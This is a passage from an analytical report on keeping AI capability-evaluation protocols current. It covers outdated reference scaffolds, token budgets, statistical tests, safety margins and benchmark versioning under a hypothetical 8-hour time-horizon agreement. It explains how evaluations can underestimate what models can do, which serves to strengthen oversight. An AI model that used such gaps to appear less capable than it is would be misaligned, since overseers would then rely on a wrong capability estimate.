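Starace predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between scaffolds on the easier questions, and Haiku did. Starace also predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This failed overall but held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of any model. Its gap on the easier questions may have been small because it answered more than 80% of them correctly with every scaffold, which left little room for a difference, though Starace's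 data are not enough to show whether this is the full explanation. A check of a reference scaffold that uses only easy tasks may therefore miss a loss that appears on difficult ones, where a threshold for advanced models is likely to lie.

A third prediction was that the multi-agent scaffold would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones. It clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for the three Claude models, but the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. Starace also expected the plan-first scaffold to do especially well on questions that came with documents to read. It did so in only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty, and that one result disappeared once Starace removed the spoiled attempts. However, only 16 questions had such documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones among them correctly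 with ReAct, so planning could not have improved their results there.

Starace switched off private reasoning for every model because its cost varied unpredictably between providers, although the preregistered plan was to leave it on. The comparison between scaffolds is still fair, but the gaps may differ in size for models that reason before they act, which is how people usually run the strongest ones.

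The gap between the best and worst scaffolds in the table can never be negative, so chance alone will produce a gap. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.9 to 13.2 points and appears to exclude zero. But a direct comparison of the same two scaffolds gives an interval from 1.6 points in favor of ReAct to 13.2 in favor of plan-first, so ReAct may be no worse. A tester who tries several rivals and reports only the best one will have the same problem. The tester can avoid this by naming the rival in advance, or by choosing it on one set of tasks and measuring the gap on another.

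### Several model families

On the harder GAIA questions, the plan-first scaffold was the best for Gemini and the worst for Haiku. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a much broader set of tests, with 9 models, 9 benchmarks and 21,730 attempts. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored 42% with the SeeAct scaffold, which works from screenshots, and 32% with Browser-Use, which automates a web browser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with Browser-Use, scoring 38% compared with 28% with SeeAct.

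GPT-5 would have come out 14 points ahead under a protocol that pinned SeeAct and 6 points behind under one that pinned Browser-Use. If the parties checked SeeAct with Claude models alone, they would conclude that it had fallen behind, but with only GPT-5 they would conclude that it was the better scaffold. Testing one model from each company may not be enough, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1, unlike GPT-5, did better with Browser-Use.

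An average across models would hide this, since a 10-point gain for one and a 10-point loss for another cancel out. It makes more sense to look at each model separately and focus on those near the threshold, because an underestimate there can change which models fall under the restrictions.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with their own general one. The specialized scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark about reproducing research results, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. The general scaffold was usually cheaper. A reference scaffold for a mixed set of tasks has to be fairly general, so it will often be less accurate than a specialized one on any one kind of task. That gap may have already existed when the parties signed. To tell whether the scaffold has fallen behind since then, they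 need either another equally general scaffold to compare it with or a record of how large the gap was at the start.

Their results on reasoning effort complicate the check further. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The claim in the paper's abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 cases include ties. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. All the models are now old, and most results come from single runs because repeating them would have cost too much. Still, testers can't assume that the highest setting gets the best performance from either scaffold, so they should try more than one setting.

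### Equal care in setting up both sides

The keepers of a protocol know their own scaffold well and have had years to fix its faults, but they may get a rival scaffold only a week before the test. Starace notes that in its original time-horizon study, METR put two to three engineer-weeks into tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less work on the others. If the reference scaffold were similarly tuned more than its rival, the check would make it look better than it is. If the rival's own developers prepare it for the test, the comparison could favor the rival instead.

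Even a small mistake in a scaffold's settings can decide the result. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave seven scaffolds the same job, which included creating a branch in an online code repository, applying a patch and opening a request to merge it. The researchers had entered a password-like credential in the wrong format in one scaffold's settings, so the repository refused every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, with a normal cost and no error in the record. Only the model's closing message mentioned the credential. After the researchers corrected it, the same setup completed the job in all three runs.

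The study is mainly about cost, but it also shows why giving two scaffolds the same token budget may not be fair. In completed runs, the median amount of text sent to the model ranged from about 15,000 tokens with the leanest scaffold to about 289,000 with the one that used the most. The figures rest on at most seven completed runs per scaffold and a varying mix of models, but the difference is roughly twentyfold. With a tight budget, the leaner scaffold could win because the other one ran out of tokens. METR's rerun at 32 million tokens is a good way to rule this out. The parties can also report the result at several budgets.

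A difference in the company's interface can also distort the comparison, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. Kapoor and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through OpenAI's older Completions interface and list this among the faults they plan to fix.

### Inspecting failures and successes

Scores alone would not have revealed the wrong credential or the answers that METR's scoring code rejected. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records from three benchmarks. They found at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 40% to 56% of the failed attempts, depending on the benchmark. They could not tell how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded. But if one scaffold runs into such obstacles more often than another, its lower score may have little to do with its design.

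Successful attempts need the same scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before they searched the records and found that the examples the scaffold showed to the model included actual test tasks. They discarded all the scaffold's results. A similar leak in a rival scaffold would make a sound reference scaffold look obsolete when the two are compared.

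Testers also have to inspect attempts by the reference scaffold and by its competitors under the same rule. METR reviewed failed attempts by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is highly biased because it looked only at failures, and correcting failures can only raise a score. In the test of Claude Code and Codex, METR had searched for attempts on which the products did unusually badly, so any bias from that search would have favored the products. They still did not beat the reference scaffold, which makes METR's conclusion somewhat stronger.

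### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A comparison can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because it is too imprecise to detect one. METR's estimates are imprecise enough to miss a large difference. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a different scaffold doubled this horizon, the new estimate would still be well inside that interval.

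When both scaffolds face the same tasks, separate intervals overstate the uncertainty in the comparison. If the suite happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both horizons fall together and their ratio changes less. METR describes the errors in its measurements as highly correlated. Testers should therefore calculate an interval for the difference or the ratio, drawing the same tasks for both scaffolds in each bootstrap sample. The share of samples in which one scaffold beats the other is less informative. Claude Code's 50.7% shows that the two estimates were nearly equal, but not whether the range of possible differences was narrow or wide.

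In the GAIA data, the software defect nearly hid a large difference between scaffolds. When Starace counted every attempt, Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.7 points higher with the multi-agent scaffold than with ReAct on the harder questions. The 95% interval ran from 0.4 points in favor of ReAct to 19.8 in favor of the multi-agent scaffold. Because the interval included zero, a tester could have reported no significant difference and kept ReAct. But the defect had spoiled 43 of the 258 multi-agent attempts and none of the ReAct attempts. Without the spoiled attempts, the difference was 22.1 points, with an interval from 11.1 to 33.1. The true difference may lie between the two estimates, since the defect occurred when the model fetched web pages and the affected questions may have been harder than average.

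Suppose that, under the 8-hour agreement, a model scores 6 hours with both the reference scaffold and the rival. The ratio of the rival's horizon to the reference horizon is 1, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.71, so the difference is not statistically significant. Yet if the 6-hour reference score is right, the interval still includes a horizon of 6 × 1.71, or about 10.3 hours, with the rival, which is well over the threshold.

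To rule out a horizon of 8 hours or more, the upper end of the interval has to be below 8/6, or about 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, the interval now extends 0.54 to either side (the natural logarithm of 1.71) and would have to extend no more than 0.29 (the logarithm of 1.33). Intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the testers would need about (0.54/0.29)², or 3.5, times as many tasks. For a model that scores 7.5 hours under both scaffolds, they would need about 70 times as many, which nobody is likely to build.

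The number of tasks is only a rough guide, because tasks that a model always passes or always fails give little information about which scaffold is better. Alier Forment and colleagues had to design their repository job three times because the first version was far too easy and the second was impossible for most of the scaffolds they tried. Extra tasks help most when they are close to the limit of what the model can do. For the strongest models, these are the long tasks that METR finds hard to make.

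The parties therefore have to decide before the check how large a loss they will tolerate. They might accept the reference scaffold only if the upper end of the interval stays below a ratio of 1.33 for every model tested. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it requires evidence that the scaffold is still good enough. If the parties instead keep the scaffold until someone shows a significant difference, a small, noisy check will nearly always lead them to keep it, and a party that wants to avoid a revision has a reason to keep the checks small.

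## How large an underestimate can slow revision build up?

A reference scaffold that passes a non-inferiority test becomes outdated again as tooling improves. How far its scores fall behind depends on how fast tooling improves, how often the parties revise the protocol, and how old the techniques in each revision already are. A simple formula connects these quantities, but it is only an illustration because tooling doesn't improve at a steady rate and nobody knows the average rate well.

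### An illustrative formula

Suppose better tooling alone doubles the time horizon that people can reach with one unchanged model every D months. The parties revise the protocol every T months. Each revision contains techniques that are already L months old when it takes effect, since the parties need time to choose, test and approve them. The revision lag, which is the age of the techniques in force, is therefore L months on the first day and L + s months after a further s months. By then the measured horizon is too low by a factor of

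F = 2^((L + s) / D)

The factor is 2^(L/D) just after a revision and 2^((L+T)/D) just before the next one.

If D = 12 and the parties revise the protocol every 24 months, using techniques that are already 12 months old, the factor runs from 2 to 8. Just before a revision, a model measured at 1 hour may really reach 8 hours, and the imaginary 8-hour agreement would leave it unrestricted. If they instead revise every 6 months, using techniques that are already 3 months old, the factor runs from about 1.2 to 1.7. Just before a revision, a model measured at about 4.8 hours then reaches 8 hours in practice.

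Frequent revision doesn't help much if the techniques are already old when they are approved. If parties revised every 6 months but took 30 months to approve each technique, the underestimate would also reach a factor of 8, and it would start at 5.7 instead of 2.

The table shows how much the result depends on D.

| D (months) | Factor, revised every 24 months, techniques 12 months old | Factor, revised every 6 months, techniques 3 months old |
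|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 to 64 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 12 | 2 to 8 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| 24 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 36 | 1.3 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Halving D squares the worst underestimate. If the parties know only that D is between 6 and 24 months, their worst underestimate could be anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold on the slow timetable, but only 1.3-fold to 2.8-fold on the fast one.

The formula also assumes the protocol used the best techniques of its time. If the parties chose a weak scaffold or a small budget at the start, the resulting loss multiplies F.

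### Why published doubling times do not give D

The best-known doubling times compare new models with older ones, whereas D describes what happens to one model after its release. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its February estimate that the 80% time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

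AISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, so its trend mostly reflects better models. METR picks a scaffold for each model, so its trend also reflects better elicitation. Using a doubling time of 4.2 months in the formula on the slow timetable would give a factor of about 380, and the parties would have to treat a model measured at 76 seconds as an 8-hour model.

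The doubling times depend on the protocol. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

To measure D directly, testers would have to keep an old model available and run it on the same tasks with the best scaffolds and budgets from each later year. Existing evidence mostly shows how much a set of changes improved performance, and seldom shows how long people took to find those changes.

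### Post-training and scaffolds

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in March 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With a basic scaffold, the raw version succeeded at about 5% of them. OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had been further trained to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded at about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

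METR then tried to improve on this with better prompts, more tools and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work, though it expected substantial room for improvement. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so it may have overestimated OpenAI's contribution. It may also have underestimated how much it could add itself, because it had no access to the model's weights and left out many obvious techniques.

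OpenAI's 26-point gain came from changing the model, and a protocol that pins dated snapshots would treat the changed model as new and test it again. This kind of gain becomes a problem for the agreement if a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because outsiders can then train the model further without submitting it for testing.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared a much wider range of techniques. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, while any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For example, GPT-3.5 with an elaborate search scaffold beat GPT-4 with basic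 prompting on a programming benchmark, at roughly 80 times the usual running cost.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who publish a technique tend to choose benchmarks where it does well. Davidson's team estimated a gain of more than 9 times for chain-of-thought prompting, but got much lower figures when they used data from other models. They also suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques, and thought some gains, such as those from taking the most common of many answers, could be made only once.

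Later evidence on scaffolds is too mixed for a single value of D to describe. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares a minimal scaffold with the best ones outside developers had built for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The advantage of the best scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then seemed to shrink. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. On AISI's own cyber tasks, better scaffolding consistently improved results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex in 2026, while two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

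### Larger token budgets

Token budgets can have a larger effect than scaffolds, and anyone who can pay for more tokens can use them. In AISI's July results, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's 80% cyber time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more. AISI wrote then that it could not calculate horizons for the strongest models without the 2.5-million cap, because they succeeded at nearly every task. The later estimate therefore relies on a fitted curve that extends beyond the tasks. But the sixfold rise for the less advanced model falls within the suite's range, and a rise that large would be enough to move a model from well below a threshold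 to well above it.

Small token budgets limit models most on long tasks. For each cyber and software task, AISI looked for the successful attempt by any model that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens needed rose in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. An 8-hour task therefore needs about 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a 1-hour task. A budget that is ample for 1-hour tasks can make 8-hour tasks impossible, so the parties have to consider the threshold when they set the budget.

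A protocol can also become outdated without any new technique, because users' token budgets can grow. In AISI's test, the twentyfold budget increase multiplied the frontier horizon by seven, a gain of about 57% for each doubling of the budget. Suppose falling prices let users double their budgets every six months at no extra cost, and the 57% gain continued. Their horizon would then double about every nine months, even with the same model and scaffold. A protocol with a pinned token budget would miss all of this improvement. The six-month figure is invented, however, and the 57% gain comes from cyber tasks alone.

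Larger inference budgets raise scores much less on other kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with a simple scaffold, compaction and the chance to submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets that published evaluations typically use. Where those budgets vary, the table lists the top of the range.

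| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

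Part of the difference arises because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for software tasks, which leaves less to gain. In its July post, AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the typical budget, which is small. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

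The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not have known which one was. This favors long attempts. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't necessarily help either. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark about organizing scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra's score changed by −1.0 points at high effort, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. But the model used only 12% more tokens at that setting, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase. Combining answers from three separate runs did not help much either.

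### Jumps and differences between models

The formula describes a smooth rise, but the evidence from cyber tasks looks more like a step. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), joint work with the security company Irregular, reported that until recently a larger token budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

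D might average 12 months over several years even if nearly all the gain arrives in two or three jumps. Parties who checked their token budget in mid-2025 could have found little loss and been badly wrong by the end of the year. A revision doesn't protect against this, since a jump can come a month after it.

The step also came with new models, so the loss varied by model. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest of their six models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones.

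Testers can get some warning of an underestimate by checking how fast a model's score is still rising at the end of the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and they treat growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget as weak. By that standard, all ten models on AISI's set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were lower bounds. A score that has levelled off is less informative, because a limit on steps or poor handling of memory can also stop it from rising.

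### A margin that widens with age

Between revisions, the parties can compensate for an aging protocol by lowering the cut-off over time. If they trusted the formula, they would divide 8 hours by F. On the slow timetable with D = 12, the cut-off would be 4 hours when a revision takes effect, 2 hours a year later and 1 hour just before the next revision. On the fast timetable, it would fall only from 6.7 hours to 4.8.

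The lower cut-off has to apply to old scores as well as new ones. Suppose a model's measured horizon is 3 hours just after a revision on the slow timetable, and the model is exempt because the cut-off is 4 hours. A year later, its real horizon is 12 hours according to the formula, but nobody has a reason to test it again. The parties would have to reapply the cut-off to every model still in use, or set it low enough at the start to cover the whole period until the next test.

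METR (2024) included a similar adjustment in an example protocol for testing whether models can act dangerously on their own. The tester measures a horizon, adjusts it for what the model might do after some months of further elicitation, and compares the result with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the developer's plans. A developer that intends to publish the weights has to allow for all the training that outsiders might do.

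METR gave no general rule for the size of the margin because it had none it felt able to defend. It did give one very cautious bound, that a model with a measured horizon below 1 hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. That bound is now mainly of historical interest, because METR calculated its later horizons differently and frontier models have long since passed 1 hour.

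Davidson and colleagues suggest building the margin into the scoring instead. In 2023, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. This is a very large margin in terms of time horizons. If a model's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found, the fitted curve puts its 10% horizon at almost 13 times the 50% one. A model with a 50% horizon of 38 minutes would then have a 10% horizon of 8 hours. A margin like this also stays the same size as the protocol ages, so it is too wide at first or too narrow later.

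A smaller margin may be enough if the developer can see what users do. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company offering its model through an API can watch for dangerous improvements and block them. It loses that option once the weights are public or stolen.

### Counting fixable failures differently

A margin treats all failures alike, although some would disappear with an hour's work on the scaffold and others might never do so. In guidelines that accompanied its 2024 protocol, METR proposed reading the records of failed attempts and sorting them by how easily someone could fix the cause:

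- A "spurious" failure has a simple cure that works on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions. Testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- A "real" failure has no obvious cure, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers try to improve the model on separate practice tasks, but let any remaining failures stand.
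- A "tradeoff" has a cure that may do harm elsewhere. A model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers may treat such failures as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

This offers some protection against faults in a pinned scaffold. When GPT-5 stopped work under Codex to offer further help to a user who wasn't there, the failure would have counted as spurious under METR's lists. Counting it as a success could be too generous, since the model might have failed the rest of the task anyway. Rerunning the task with the problem fixed gives better evidence but changes part of the protocol.

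The lists themselves can become outdated. METR classed a model's trouble fitting information from a long task into its memory as a real failure, and the loss of information when a scaffold drops old messages as a tradeoff. On ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction prevented much of this loss. A tester who followed the 2024 lists could have left those failures unfixed and reported a score far below what the model could do.

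METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses, but it proposed some checks. An outside reviewer can read the records to see whether the testers sorted the failures properly. Later, another team can try to beat the reported score, and the testers can compare their projected figure with what people have achieved. Doing this for several models would also provide the missing estimates of D. Testers would have to avoid counting the same gain twice, because once they have given credit for easily fixed failures, the margin only needs to cover the remaining improvements.

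### The cost of a margin that is too wide

A wide margin can restrict models that no one could bring to 8 hours. Suppose the parties assume D = 12 on the slow timetable, so the cut-off falls to 1 hour just before a revision. If D is really 36, tooling has only doubled the horizon since the techniques were current, and the cut-off should be 4 hours. Every model that measures between 1 and 4 hours faces restrictions, although its real horizon is between 2 and 8 hours.

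The same mistake does less damage on the fast timetable. The parties would set the cut-off at 4.8 hours when it should be 6.7, and would wrongly restrict models with real horizons between about 5.7 and 8 hours. Frequent revision therefore limits the harm both from failing to restrict dangerous models and from restricting harmless ones.

Published doubling times show how early a margin would restrict new models. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the best models take a little over a year to go from 1 hour to 8. If tooling had in fact added nothing, the cut-off of 1 hour would have restricted them about a year too soon. Developers would have good reason to oppose such a rule, or to leave an agreement containing it.

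To avoid excessive caution, METR's 2024 protocol uses the first result as an early warning. METR suggests that when a model crosses a cautious threshold, the developer should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. Under the 8-hour agreement, a model that measured 8 hours or more would face restrictions, one below the lowered cut-off would not, and one in between would get a second test with current scaffolds and larger budgets. Each attempt need not be prohibitively expensive. In AISI's March 2026 study, attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, though a reliable result takes many attempts.

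METR recognized that the designers of the second test know which model they are about to test and what the result will mean for its developer, who may press them for a test that the model will pass. For this reason, METR wanted independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine any new test. The risk also grows with the number of models that need a second test. Just before a revision, every model between 1 and 8 hours would need one under the slow timetable, compared with only those between 4.8 and 8 hours under the fast one.

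## How are protocol versions marked, and which changes break comparability?

After a revision, scores from the old and new protocols will circulate together, as the two kinds of ARC-AGI-3 score did. Readers need to know whether the scores are comparable, and a tester who doubts an old score needs to know how to rerun the old test. A date or sequential number identifies a version but doesn't show whether the change was a corrected typo or a fourfold increase in the token budget. The budget increase is a comparability break, meaning that readers can't compare old and new scores without further work.

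### A number and a letter

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, that run on the institute's testing software, Inspect. Its *Task Versioning* rules give every test a two-part label, such as 3-A.

The number increases when a change could make the same model score differently. Such changes include a bug fix that affects results, a new scoring rule, different data, a reworded prompt, or a new time limit. The letter advances when the way users call the test changes. Renaming an option from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" advances the letter because commands with the old name will fail. Adding an option to shuffle the questions does too, because older versions will reject commands that use it.

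New tests start at version 1-A. The number and letter increase independently and never reset, so 1-C can become 2-C, or 2-D if both change, but never 2-A. Anyone who raises either one must add an entry to the test's changelog. Related tests share a changelog and change versions together, so a change to one test can raise the version of another.

The version number goes up whenever a change might affect results, so it doesn't indicate the size or direction of the effect. Readers need the changelog for that, and often new runs as well.

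### The MLE-bench example

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-bench, in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A tester runs GPT-4o at version 3-A, and it makes a valid submission in 90.9% of the competitions. The tester then updates the software and runs GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. The second run is recorded as version 4-B.

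According to the changelog, 4-B raised the time limit to 6 minutes and let users set the number of processors and the amount of memory. The longer limit raised the version number because it could improve scores, while the new options raised the letter. Some or all of GPT-5's 4.6-point lead may therefore come from the extra time. Rerunning one model so that both are tested on the same version reduces the lead to 3.5 points on 4-B or 3.1 on 3-A. Inspect Evals describes the scores as illustrative, and all three leads are well within the margin of error, so the example doesn't show how much the time limit matters.

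To get 3-A back, a tester searches the project's history for the change that introduced 4-B and installs the code from just before that change. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* advises checking the version the program reports before starting the run. Installing old code doesn't restore the outside services it depends on. In February 2026, Inspect Evals dropped two competitions because Kaggle no longer lets users accept their rules. A tester can still install a version that includes them, but can't run it in full without a saved copy of the competitions' data.

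### Borderline changes

The changelog for *MLE-bench* in Inspect Evals has entries from 10 February to 11 June 2026, the first two of which use an older numbering scheme. The number in the version label rose four times between 3-A on 19 February and 7-F on 11 June.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4-B | 26 February | Longer time limit; options for processors and memory |
| 5-B | 18 March | Copy of the benchmark's code in the test container pinned to match the rest of the package |
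| 5-C and 5-D | 23 and 24 March | Options for graphics processors and for skipping a check of competition rules |
| 6-D | 24 March | Newer revision of the original benchmark's code |
| 6-E | 9 April | Fix for simultaneous runs overwriting each other's configuration files; option for extra container settings |
| 7-E | 21 April | New default scaffold |
| 7-F | 11 June | Options for other kinds of sandbox |

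Even a small change can break comparability, as in version 7-E. The old scaffold could get stuck when a content filter kept stopping the model's replies. The new scaffold fixed this, but it also added one sentence to the message sent to a stalled model, reminding it to submit its answer. Inspect Evals warns that the reminder may lead models to submit earlier.

Version 6-E is harder to classify. Before the fix, a run could apparently have picked up another run's hardware settings, which might have changed its score, but Inspect Evals raised only the letter. Under the 8-hour agreement, a party that wanted an old score to stand would have a reason to argue for raising only the letter in such cases, so the parties need to decide in advance who settles them.

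Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a three-part version number, with each part defined by what users should do with their old results. If the first part rises, for instance because a task, prompt or tool has changed, users must run the models again. If the second rises, they only need to regrade the saved attempts, and if the third rises, the old scores remain valid. The latest release removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task an 8-hour time limit, so it became version 4.0 instead of 3.1.

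This is more informative than a single number that rises for both grading fixes and new scaffolds. But Terminal-Bench keeps old scores when it pins a dependency that used to change, whereas Inspect Evals raised MLE-bench's version number when it pinned the container's code. For an agreement, raising the number is safer, because testers may not know which code the earlier runs used.

### What the version leaves out

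Two results with the same version number are comparable only if the testers also used the same settings, although Inspect Evals' guide to older versions treats a matching number as enough. In MLE-bench, a tester can replace the default scaffold and the grader, allow more than the standard single processor, or switch to different sandbox software without changing the version number. The version number also doesn't identify the model or the company hosting it.

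An Epoch AI newsletter post, which gives its writers' own views, describes how much these other choices can matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, four widely used testing programs had different prompts and default randomness settings ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Changing the scaffold had a clearer effect on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, shifting scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

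Vats and Golev found smaller effects in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models under three scaffolds on 50 tasks, and each model's success rates differed by no more than 8 points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by as much as 40 times, so two runs with similar scores may have needed very different token budgets. The configuration of the computers can also shift coding scores by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

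Epoch AI found that an open model's score on GPQA-Diamond depended on which company hosted it. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, cut answers off before the advertised length limit, or refused requests that came too quickly. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't do in its regular testing, so a careful tester would probably see smaller differences. It also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This complicates testing under an agreement, which would usually happen soon after a model's release.

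### The contents of a run record

Inspect records most of these details separately from the task version. For each run, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for:

- the scaffold and its settings
- the version of each software package, the exact revision of the code, and whether anyone had changed the code without saving a new revision
- the model's name, the web address used to reach it if the tester overrode the default, and its settings
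- the limits on tokens, messages, time and cost
- the sandbox type and any configuration file
- any settings changed during the run, and any switch to a fallback model

UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that another tester can export the configuration and use it to start the same run. By default, though, Inspect keeps the full requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls. The parties to a dispute over a score near the threshold would want all of them, so the protocol should require full logging. Even full logs can't show what software the model's host was running.

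Published results seldom include this much detail. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) opens with two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. The scores were produced with different scaffolds, and the version tag on the official scaffold had since changed. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

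They then rated how fully twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks described the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost and the failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four on older benchmarks without agents. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models.

None of the papers identified its container by a digest, which is a code calculated from the container's contents that changes if anything inside does. Several gave a tag instead, which is a name that a project can later attach to a different container. MLE-bench provides instructions for building its container, but two people who follow them may end up with slightly different containers.

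One person did all the scoring, and for two of the papers used only the abstract and the project's public description. The audit also provides little evidence about current practice, because it covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks and not recent reports of results. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and recommend having the scaffold write a record automatically after each run. Automatic records would also suit an agreement, since nobody would have to remember which settings they used.

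### A proposal for a common specification

A run record reveals differences between tests but doesn't remove them. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (first posted February 2026), Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that any comparison of models as agents should use one common specification for everything around the model. It would fix how the scaffold calls the model, presents and shortens the history, and reads requests to use tools. For example, a tool request with a stray comma may fail under a scaffold that rejects it but succeed under one that repairs it.

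Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and environment. But each task would need an automatic check for success and an environment that testers can reset to exactly the same state. The specification would also define common measures and failure categories, and set a single judge model for answers that programs cannot grade. Developers could still design their products as they liked.

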